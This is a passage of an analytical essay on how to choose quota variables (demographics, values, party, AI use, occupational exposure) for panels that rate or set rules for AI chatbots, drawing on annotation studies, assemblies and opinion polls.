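The total variance includes differences between texts. For example, almost everyone rates a slur as more toxic than a weather report. A quota affects only disagreement about the same text, so the last column below excludes variation between texts. For the tweets, the text accounts for about 57% of the variance. The raters' characteristics explain 4.5 points of the remaining 43%, or about a tenth of it.

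| What people rated | Known about the raters | Share of all variance explained | Share of disagreement about the same text explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of posts from three sites | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
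| Acceptability of actions described on Reddit | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |

Even stratifying on variables that explain 14% of the variance would lower a panel's typical error by only about 7%. By comparison, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, so the method does find strong predictors where they exist.

Hu and Collier's model estimates one average effect for each characteristic across all the texts. It would miss a group that disagrees strongly with others about a few texts and agrees about the rest, or one that is stricter on some and more lenient on others. Some of the unexplained variance also comes from carelessness or mood, which no quota can balance, rather than from stable differences between people.

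### Differences between people in the same group

A group's average can tell us little about its members, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much demographic groups help predict a person's ratings once a model has seen some of them. The researchers trained models on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people. One version had extra components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Another had the same components, but with people shuffled between groups at random. The models with real groups predicted ratings no better than those with random groups.

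Organisers usually know a volunteer's demographics but haven't seen any of their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by training a language model on five sets of ratings, one of which concerned the safety of chatbot conversations, and giving it each rater's age, gender, race and education. For people whose ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, but a number identifying each rater improved them much more. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

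The researchers also found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater had a unique combination of characteristics, which let the model identify that person. The model had learned how these individuals rated things, but little about groups such as graduates or 40-year-olds.

The chatbot data had only 104 raters, so race or age may affect ratings even though the model found no pattern. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, and this study is the more relevant of the two for a panel of strangers.

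There is similar evidence about what people ask of AI in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal model. They then looked for demographic differences:

- Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth and helpfulness, which 23% of all participants requested.
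- People with postgraduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness.
- People from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty.

These are large gaps by survey standards, but the earlier formula squares them. If half the public are men, each half is about 6 points from the average on warmth, so exact gender strata would remove

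$$\frac{0.0625^2}{0.23\times0.77}\approx 2\%$$

of the variance. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these results exploratory. They also used the same data to choose which categories to compare and to test them, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

### Where demographics do matter

A weak average effect can hide a strong one on particular subjects. The clearest example comes from DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations that people had steered towards harmful content. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited 123 Americans to rate 350 conversations each. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and race, and removed 19 raters for careless work.

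Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 White raters, a gap of 34 percentage points. They chose the conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points.

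In this case, including Black people would help a rating sample and a deliberating panel in different ways. About 12% of Americans are Black. If everyone else rated as the White raters did, leaving Black people out of a proportional sample would lower the share who call the conversation unsafe by only about four percentage points. On a deliberating panel, a Black member could explain what lynching trees were and why the chatbot's answer is offensive, and the others might change their minds. This is Young's argument for including social perspectives, and it doesn't depend on how much variance race explains.

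Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found that neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to safety ratings, but combinations of the two did. They used a multilevel model on ratings from 252 people in the US and India. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely than White men to call one unsafe. A quota on race or gender alone wouldn't separate these groups. However, some of the groups were very small. Only 24 raters were East Asian, so the estimates for East Asian women depend on even fewer people.

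It's hard to say how much of the variance in these ratings comes from demographics overall. In Homan and colleagues' model, race, gender, age, education and the phase of the project in which people gave their ratings together explain about 28%. Demographics alone must explain less, because phase made the largest difference, and the phases used different raters and partly different conversations. Once the model accounted for who had rated which conversation, adding the same variables raised the explained share only from 58.8% to 60.4%. Demographics may still matter despite this small rise, because a person's own average already includes any effect of their age or race.

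*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that demographic differences in how people rate AI images depend on the kind of harm. Black raters agreed more closely than others with assessments based on the safety policy when an image involved bias, while Latinx raters disagreed more about explicit content. The researchers didn't record the demographics of the people who applied the policy, so they couldn't separate the effect of expertise from that of background.

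Organisers can test whether a group matters for their own subject before they set quotas. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose an index that compares how much members of a group agree with one another, $C_I$, with how much they agree with everyone else, $C_X$:

$$\text{GAI}=\frac{C_I}{C_X}.$$

If the agreement score is 0.30 among people over 55 and 0.20 between them and younger people, the index is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. An index of 1 means that being over 55 has little to do with people's ratings. To test whether a high index could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle people's demographic details many times and check how often the shuffled groups score as high.

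Organisers could calculate the index for each variable on their list in a pilot with a few dozen sample replies. The index can be misleading when overall agreement is low, since agreement of 0.03 within a group and 0.02 outside it also gives 1.5. A low score isn't a reason to drop a variable that organisers included for the experience its members bring.

### Do values predict better?

Values seem a more promising predictor, because a person who puts free speech first should dislike refusals whatever their age. The best recent evidence comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Their method has three steps:

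1. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them.
2. A second model uses this description to predict the person's other ratings.
3. The researchers compare its errors with those of a model that knows nothing about the person. The reduction in error measures how much useful information the description contains.

Past ratings were the best predictor. The written profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' useful information on each of the four large datasets, which included DICES. Demographics gave a small and mostly insignificant improvement, except on a political opinion survey, where party affiliation predicted a lot. Another dataset, PRISM, was too small to give clear results. Profiles and demographics together generally predicted better than either alone, so organisers don't have to choose between them.

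Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into a few clusters and gave each cluster one shared profile. For DICES, two clusters preserved 60% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. They preserved less information for hate speech and for a large set of moral judgements, where disagreement may not follow a few patterns.

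But the model in this study inferred people's values from their ratings, not from anything they stated, so the result partly means that people who rate one conversation strictly also rate the next one strictly. A volunteer who ticks "freedom matters more to me than protection" might not rate that way. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the participant picked the reply with the most factual errors, although truthfulness was the quality that participants requested most. Users didn't always notice the mistakes, so they may have sincerely wanted truthfulness, but a stated value doesn't predict a choice if people can't tell which reply fits it.

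Evidence on stated values and attitudes is older and mostly concerns offensive posts. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite work, including a 2022 study by Sap and others, in which raters' attitudes to racism affected how they judged racist language. Homan and colleagues report that in Sap's data, raters' characteristics were more strongly related to their judgements of anti-Black posts than of vulgar posts. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) mention another team's finding that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics.

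So attitudes close to the subject seem to help, but the gain can be modest. For the tweets in Hu and Collier's comparison, demographics and attitudes together explained only a tenth of the disagreement about the same tweet.

None of the studies above gave people a general values questionnaire and then had them rate AI replies, which is how researchers would test such a questionnaire as a quota variable. One family of these questionnaires is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, such as security and tradition. Another, the moral foundations questionnaire, scores people on concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. An easy first step would be to use PRISM, which holds people's own descriptions of their values alongside their ratings.

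### Which questions, and how many categories

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's results suggest that a general list of values would waste much of the form. They coded the instructions with a list based on Schwartz's theory, and nobody asked AI for several of its values, including forgiveness, inner harmony and self-respect. Truthfulness would also make a poor quota, as PRISM's importance ratings already suggested. Almost half the participants requested it and nobody opposed it, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted expert consensus and others wanted unpopular views.

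People disagreed more openly on two subjects. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails on what AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. Few people raised either subject unprompted, so organisers would need to ask everyone directly. Free-text answers also aren't a practical basis for quotas, because many volunteers' categories would depend on who read their form. When two researchers coded the same answers, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

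Alternatively, volunteers could rate perhaps ten sample replies when they register, and organisers could group the volunteers by their pattern of ratings, as Sorensen and colleagues did. This uses the best predictor available and is quicker than sorting statements, as Dryzek and Niemeyer propose. However, a national sample would have to rate the same replies to set a target share for each group.

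Organisers have to sort the answers into categories, whatever questions they ask. If a score for a value follows a bell curve and predicts ratings linearly, dividing it into equal groups loses some of its predictive power, as the table shows.

| Equal categories | Share of predictive power kept | Seats per category on a panel of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 20 |
| 3 | 79% | 13 or 14 |
| 4 | 86% | 10 |
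| 8 | 95% | 5 |

Three or four categories are enough, because going from four to eight gains only nine percentage points and doubles the number of quotas the pool has to meet.

Careless answers matter more than the number of categories. Random error in a score reduces the share of variance it explains in proportion to its reliability. If a value measured without error explained 20% of the variance in ratings, a single question with a reliability of 0.4 would explain only 8%, while the average of five such questions would explain about 15%. Dividing that average into three categories would lower the share to about 12%, and stratifying a panel by those categories would reduce the typical error from chance by 6%.

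A values quota could do more to correct for self-selection. Suppose half the public puts freedom before protection, but 70% of volunteers do. If 30% of people who put freedom first support a new restriction and 70% of everyone else does, public support is 50%. Support on panels drawn without the quota would average 42%. The quota would correct this unless volunteers also differ from other people who share their priority, as the AIMS comparison suggests they might.

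### Choosing people by their values in order to set values

Like a quota on attitudes to AI, a values quota largely determines a rating sample's result in advance if people answer the same question on the form and in the exercise. It determines much less when people have to apply their values to cases. Two people who both put freedom first can disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss extreme diets with a 15-year-old. One may think freedom belongs only to adults, while the other may care more about a teenager's access to honest information. Members of a deliberating panel can also decide that the choice between freedom and protection was badly framed, which they couldn't do in a survey.

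A panel that sets values may reasonably be chosen partly by values, as long as the selection form asks about broad priorities and the panel decides on specific rules. Leaving values off the form doesn't make the panel neutral, just as leaving out opinions didn't make the Swedish food panel neutral. For a rating sample, it's usually better to record values and weight the results afterwards, so readers can see the figures with and without the adjustment.

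The target can also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a society where everyone has a personal AI assistant and values change over time. Each assistant pulls its user back towards its stored record of the user's past values. They warn that assistants which don't adapt could lock people into old values. The simulation isn't evidence of how fast this happens, and it didn't involve panels. But if something similar happens, a company that trains its chatbot on one panel's values and then surveys its own users to set the next panel's targets would partly be measuring its own influence. A new survey that includes people who don't use the chatbot would reduce the problem.

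## Party and ideology as quota variables

Party is a simpler quota variable than a score on a values questionnaire, because election results provide the target and most people can say how they voted. Organisers who leave out politics are using demographics as a proxy for it, which hasn't worked well on climate panels.

### Do demographic quotas balance politics?

In 2021 the Sortition Foundation wrote to 14,400 addresses in Herefordshire, England, to recruit a citizens' assembly on climate. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, 520 people registered, and a selection algorithm drew 48 of them to represent the county's population.

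*Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent* (Coxcoon, 2024) used a follow-up survey to compare the assembly members' political identity with the county's political make-up. Conservative voters were significantly underrepresented in the assembly.

Her test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a group without replacement. If a county has $N$ voters, $K$ of them Conservative, then the probability that $n$ randomly chosen voters include exactly $x$ Conservatives is

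$$\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Adding up this probability for $x$ and every smaller number gives the chance that luck alone would produce a shortage at least as large. Suppose 40% of a county's voters are Conservative and 40 members answer the survey. We'd expect 16 Conservatives. A random draw would include 11 or fewer about 7% of the time and 10 or fewer about 3.5% of the time. So an assembly of this size has to be about six Conservatives short before the shortage is statistically significant, and a significant result is unlikely to reflect a trivial imbalance.

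The survey took place after the assembly, so some Conservative members may not have replied. Recruitment data from three later climate panels avoid this problem because they cover people at the point of volunteering. Coxcoon found that Conservative voters volunteered at lower rates than supporters of left-leaning parties on those panels too. Coxcoon, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of politically right-leaning residents’ attitudes to climate assemblies*, combine evidence from several assemblies with a new survey and also conclude that political identity affects people's willingness to take part.

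The shortage therefore begins before the final draw. If older rural men who vote Conservative ignore the letter, the quotas for older people, rural residents and men will fill with people who vote for someone else.

A party quota could probably have corrected the party balance in Herefordshire. Even if only 15% of the 520 volunteers had been Conservatives, there would have been 78 candidates for the 19 places that a 40% quota would have reserved for them on the 48-seat panel. The quota would have been feasible, although each Conservative would have had a 24% chance of selection, compared with about 7% for everyone else.

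These panels were all about climate, and a different party's supporters might stay away from a panel on AI. The closest evidence on AI comes from the Polis exercise on Americans' views, which used demographic quotas but still had slightly too many Democrats.

### Four ways to measure politics

The organisers of the 50-member Citizens' Assembly on Brexit balanced it on referendum vote as well as age, sex, ethnicity, social class and place of residence. According to the assembly's director, Renwick (2017), 25 members had voted Leave, 22 had voted Remain and three hadn't voted.

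The assembly balanced Leave and Remain voters almost perfectly, but it had too few non-voters. Turnout in the referendum was 72%, so people who didn't vote should have had about 14 of the 50 seats. Organisers who set quotas from an election result have to add non-voters separately, because the result only covers people who voted.

**Voting intention.** Sweden's 2024 climate assembly asked volunteers which party they would vote for that day. This question picks up people who have changed parties since the last election, but organisers have to take the target from opinion polls and include a category for undecided volunteers.

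**Party registration.** Many US states record a party on the voter roll. Organisers could use the roll to check the party applicants report and to see the party of people who ignore the invitation. If 4% of registered Democrats and 2% of registered Republicans volunteer, 10,000 letters split evenly would bring in 200 Democrats and 100 Republicans. Sending two thirds of the letters to Republicans would bring in about 133 of each, without any correction in the final draw. Pollsters already sample from such lists. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,002 people drawn from a national voter file. But a voter file leaves out unregistered people, and some states, including Georgia, don't register voters by party.

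For **left–right self-placement**, volunteers place themselves on a scale, for example from 0 for left to 10 for right. The scale covers non-voters and works in countries with many small parties. The quota target has to come from a survey, and many people without firm views choose the middle.

### How far party divides Americans on AI

In the US, party predicts some opinions on AI moderately well and others not at all, so the benefit of a party quota depends on the panel's question.

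The widest partisan gap in recent polls is over data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies are building. In October 2026 the University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely voters in the state. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres.

A national poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers.

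Answers about slowing AI development depend on what people would have to give up. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules on safety and data security even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether the US should slow down if it might fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters in particular also wanted to keep the lead. An organiser who looked only at the Gallup question would conclude that party hardly matters.

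The parties also disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether anyone should. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

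Wording matters even on the question of whether to regulate AI. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports no partisan divide over strict government regulation of AI, although the pollsters had expected Democrats to favor it more. In a Georgia poll, however, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than companies regulating themselves. Mentioning companies may have brought out the parties' usual disagreement about business, but the gap may also reflect the fact that the poll covered only one state.

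Party barely predicts how people feel about AI in general or whether they use it. Anderson and Bishop report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots in February 2026. Age was a far better predictor of use: 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. An age quota, which nearly every panel already has, therefore does more than a party quota to balance a panel between people who use chatbots and people who don't.

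The table uses these gaps to show, in two ways, what a party quota would achieve. For simplicity, it assumes the public is half Democrats and half Republicans. The middle column uses the earlier formula for exact strata. The last column gives the average error on a panel of 40 with 26 Democrats and 14 Republicans, if each group is typical of its party.

| Opinion | Gap between the parties | Variance removed by an exact party quota | Error on a panel with 26 Democrats and 14 Republicans |
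|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes more data centres (Georgia) | 32 points | 11% | 4.8 points |
| AI is developing too fast | about 25 points | 7% | 3.8 points |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 21 points | 5% | 3.2 points |
| US should coordinate with other countries | about 20 points | 4% | 3.0 points |
| Trusts the US to regulate AI | 18 points | 3% | 2.7 points |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 9 points | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
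| More concerned than excited | 1 point | under 0.1% | 0.2 points |

Even on data centres, a badly lopsided panel would be off by less than two seats. That error is small for such a visible imbalance, but it could change a close vote, and self-selection within each party could make it larger.

Party probably matters more for how a chatbot should discuss politics, which none of these questions cover. It also mattered more for the political opinion survey in the research on value profiles. If a panel has to judge whether a chatbot's summary of the gun control debate is fair, Democrats and Republicans are likely to notice different omissions. A pilot with sample replies would show how much they disagree.

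### Reasons to balance on politics anyway

A panel's critics can see its party balance much more easily than its balance on attitudes to AI. The Electoral Reform Society's *Citizens’ Assembly finds UK voters want ‘soft Brexit’* (2017) lists endorsements of the Brexit assembly from both sides, including the Conservative Bernard Jenkin, Labour's Chuka Umunna and the Leave supporter Harsimrat Kaur. The membership doesn't fully explain these endorsements, because an advisory board with supporters of both sides had also vetted the briefing papers. But it would have been hard to get Leave supporters to endorse an assembly with 35 Remain voters.

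Political balance also helps organisers answer accusations of bias. Equality by Lot's *McCrae* (2025) introduces a column from the British magazine The Conservative Woman and summarises the usual objection from the right, that governments use assemblies to promote an unpopular left-wing agenda. This criticism has some substance if an assembly has too few Conservatives, whether or not the shortage affected the recommendations. A party quota addresses only the assembly's membership, so critics can still object to its question, experts or funder.

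An AI company has particular reason to worry about such accusations. If it publishes rules on how its chatbot discusses immigration, and a journalist finds that three quarters of the panel voted for one party, few supporters of the other party will be reassured to learn that the panel matched the census on age and gender.

Professional pollsters balance on politics too. Gottfried and colleagues report that Pew weights its surveys on party affiliation and on turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election, as well as on demographics. Pew counts people as voters only if a national registry confirms that they voted, but it relies on their own reports of whom they voted for.

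Organisers may also want to balance a panel on the characteristics the public considers important. Survey experiments can test how much weight people give to party.

### Objections

**Party quotas could make members think as partisans.** Someone who has just written "Republican" on a form may arrive ready to defend the party's position, even on a question she had never connected with politics. This would be especially unfortunate for a panel on AI, because the parties still mostly agree on many AI questions.

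Asking about several subjects in an early questionnaire would reduce this risk and make lying harder. Even when everyone knows about the quota, members don't always vote in blocs. The Brexit assembly chose members by how they had voted on Brexit itself, yet a clear majority backed keeping free movement of people from the EU while making full use of existing controls. Of the 50 members, 25 had voted Remain or not voted, so if everyone took part, some Leave voters must have supported this option. Renwick took the results as evidence that the public can think about Brexit with more subtlety than the political debate suggests, though he was judging an assembly he had directed.

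**Party quotas can leave out people who don't support a party.** The Brexit assembly's missing non-voters are one example. Independents raise a further problem, because their views on AI don't always fall between those of the two parties. Navigator Research found that net favourability towards AI (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents. In a June 2026 poll cited by the Miami Herald, 76% of Democrats supported a formal review process for AI models, compared with 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents. Independents were in the middle on fear of losing work to AI, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans were worried.

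A panel can have separate quotas for independents and non-voters, but organisers must first decide who counts as independent. Pew asks independents which party they lean towards and counts them with that party. In its 2026 survey, this left only about 6% of adults outside the two parties, which is two or three seats on a panel of 40. Without the follow-up question, the group is much larger. Organisers should use the same question and categories as the survey that supplies their target. Counting people who lean towards a party separately is probably better for panels on AI, since the polls above suggest that independents can have distinctive views. Non-voters are harder to recruit, because people who don't vote may not want to spend several days on a panel either, so organisers may have to approach them in person or pay them more.

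Political categories don't transfer well between countries. A quota for Democrats and Republicans is meaningless in Kenya, and parties that share a label can disagree about technology. The categories can be misleading even within one country. Coxcoon and colleagues found that Conservative and Reform UK supporters in rural England resisted local climate policies for different reasons. Conservatives' resistance came more from national identity and a wish to protect the countryside, while Reform supporters' resistance was more ideological. A panel could fill a quota for "the right" with Conservatives and include no Reform supporters.

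Organisers of a panel in one country can solve this by using that country's own parties and separating any whose supporters are likely to disagree about the panel's subject. For an international exercise, they can set quotas within each country. Spreading 1,000 people evenly over 19 countries would give each about 53 participants, enough for three broad groups on a left–right scale but not for every party. The groups needn't mean the same thing everywhere, because the quotas are meant to make each national sample resemble its own public. But analysts shouldn't combine the right-wing participants from all 19 countries and report what "the right" thinks about AI.

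Republicans' and Democrats' views on AI keep changing. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, but this 13-point gap had disappeared by 2025. The gap in confidence in the government reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%, probably because Donald Trump had become president and people were partly judging who was in charge. Rose similarly attributes Democrats' and independents' low trust in the federal government on AI to Republican majorities in Washington.

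Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their views of AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful partisan difference in 2024 in confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years later, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked that confidence. The Washington Times (2026) describes the same pattern in company reputation rankings. The gaps may keep growing, since few Americans yet think either party is better at handling AI, and both parties have an incentive to change that.

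An organiser therefore can't assume that a party quota that had little effect in 2025 will have little effect in 2027, or that it will protect the same opinions. But party quotas are less affected by these changes than attitude quotas. If 19 seats go to Republicans, those panel members will hold whatever views Republicans hold at the time, as long as the volunteers are typical of their party. A quota on confidence in government regulation based on the 2024 figures would have set the wrong target for the number of sceptics by 2026.

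## Users, non-users, exposed workers and experts

Two people who vote for the same party can have very different dealings with AI. One may draft emails with a chatbot every day, while the other has never used one but was turned down for a job by a screening program. An organiser might care about this difference because such people may also differ in their stake in the decision, what they know, and what they stand to gain.

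The argument from stake rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Criteria for a representative citizens' assembly* (2019), a post on a sortition blog, raises the question of whether an assembly should draw on the electoral roll or open its pool to "all affected interests". A national electoral roll is too narrow for a chatbot with users around the world, though the principle is hard to apply to a product that affects nearly everyone a little, including people who never use it. The principle gives clearer guidance on narrow decisions, such as whether a council may use an algorithm to check benefit claims. But it doesn't settle how many seats each group should get. Some people would give more influence to those with more at stake, which requires measuring the stakes.

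Another argument is based on what people know. Regular users have seen a chatbot invent a reference or misread a question, and Huang and colleagues note that people disproportionately harmed by a technology are well placed to recognise its harms.

To limit conflicts of interest, I'd exclude employees of the company that commissioned the panel, but not people whose interest comes from being affected by AI. A translator who has lost work to AI has a stake and useful knowledge, though she also gains if the panel recommends restrictions. Courts would exclude a juror with an interest in the case, but a panel on AI rules is closer to an election, where people who would benefit from a tax cut can still vote, because panel members are helping to make rules that they will live under.

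### Users and non-users

In the US, how often people use AI predicts their opinion of it better than party affiliation does. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025, and its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) breaks down their answers by how often they used AI in their personal lives.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Have some or a lot of trust in AI's information | Think AI will make society better | Think AI will make society worse |
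|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 19% | 65% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 37% | 54% |

By the earlier formula, exact strata for these four groups would remove about 25% of the variance in trust and 14% of the variance in whether people think AI will make society better. They would remove only 7% of the variance in whether people think AI will make society worse, because occasional users are almost as pessimistic as people who never use AI. For comparison, strata for party would remove 11% of the variance in views on data centres, where the previous section found the widest party gap.

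Other surveys show similar gaps. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 71% of daily users of generative AI consider it just another advance that humans will learn to use, compared with 35% of people who never use it. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), views of AI's impact varied little by age or gender. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports that 56% of workers who hadn't used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work at least weekly.

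The NORC figures also give a rough estimate of how a panel would change if organisers admitted only people who have used AI. Among the roughly 63% who use it at least occasionally, 68% trust its information and 47% think it will make society better. A typical panel of 40 users would therefore include 27 people who trust AI's information and 19 who expect it to improve society, compared with 20 and 15 on a panel that matched the public. Collective Constitutional AI screened participants on their reading and conversations about AI rather than their use of it, so its filter may have had a smaller effect.

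An age quota doesn't make a panel of chatbot users representative of older people, because the panel would fill its places for older people from the minority of them who use chatbots.

The missing people also have reasons for not using chatbots that are relevant to the panel's work. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 60% of non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about what happens to their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Only 29% cited not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason, and it is the only reason on the list that a short lesson could remove.

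### Why the categories need a date

A quota on AI use goes out of date faster than almost any other. According to NORC, the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. On a panel of 40, that lowers the target for non-users from 20 to 15.

The definition of use can matter as much as the date. When Pew asked specifically about chatbots in February 2026, 51% of adults said they didn't use them, which would bring the target back to 20. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% in the same survey said they read the AI summaries above search results. So at least 11% of adults read AI-written text without using a chatbot, and another 10% weren't sure whether they read the summaries. If a form asks "Do you use AI?", all these people have to guess what the organiser means. It's better to name the product and the period, for example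 "How often did you use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the past month?"

The kind of person in each category also changes over time. In 2023 most people didn't use chatbots, so non-use revealed little about a person. Now that chatbots are free and familiar, non-users are more likely to have decided against them. Two thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey thought they were unlikely to start using them within a year.

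Users as a group may be becoming less enthusiastic about AI. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, but 48% of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. A panel with the right number of users could therefore still have too many or too few enthusiasts if most of its users were 25 or most were 60.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

The gap between users and non-users could arise because using AI makes people like it, or because people who like AI choose to use it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but a one-time survey can't show this. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis of Pew data can't separate an effect of use on attitudes from an effect of attitudes on use. Controlling for demographics doesn't solve the problem. After adjusting for age, gender, education,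 income, occupation and ethnicity, the Tony Blair Institute still found weekly users 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society, but it acknowledges that the relationship may be circular.

Experiments can separate the two, because researchers randomly assign who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 British adults three work tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was more likely to see AI as good for themselves and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. But all the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so the study doesn't show how people who avoid chatbots would react.

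*Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) also found that use increases acceptance. Participants had three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Guided exploration with no practical task raised acceptance most, and it also encouraged uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. A first conversation may have narrower effects. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that it shifted people's immediate attitudes but not their hopes for AI's effect on society.

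Use does change some opinions, but self-selection must also explain part of the gap between users and non-users, since many non-users stay away because of what they already think. National trends also suggest that opinion doesn't simply improve as use spreads. Quinnipiac (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also reports that attitudes worsened as familiarity grew. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios between early 2022 and mid-2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025).

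A quota on AI use protects a panel against chance imbalance as long as use and opinion are correlated, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when deciding whether to screen out non-users. Screening would lose little if a few hours with a chatbot would bring non-users round to the users' view, but those who object on privacy grounds will probably still object after trying one.

Instead of screening out non-users, organisers could admit them and let them try a chatbot on the first morning. But the experiments also suggest that this session could itself make them more favourable to AI, especially if it mainly shows impressive features. Organisers should record members' attitudes before any demonstration and show failures as well as successes.

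A quota on AI use doesn't fix self-selection either. In the AIMS comparison, differences in experience with AI explained little of the gap between the two samples.

### Exposed workers

A person who never uses AI can still lose work to it. Economists estimate this possibility with occupational exposure indices, most of which start from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) sets its own index for robots beside three well-known ones for AI:

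- Felten and colleagues link the abilities an occupation needs to the things AI can do, such as recognising images.
- Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could greatly reduce the time a task takes.
- Webb compares the descriptions of tasks with the text of AI patents.

An index built from tasks is usually a weighted average. If task $t$ has an exposure rating $e_t$ and an importance $w_{jt}$ in occupation $j$, the occupation's score is

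$$E_j=\frac{\sum_t w_{jt}\,e_t}{\sum_t w_{jt}}.$$

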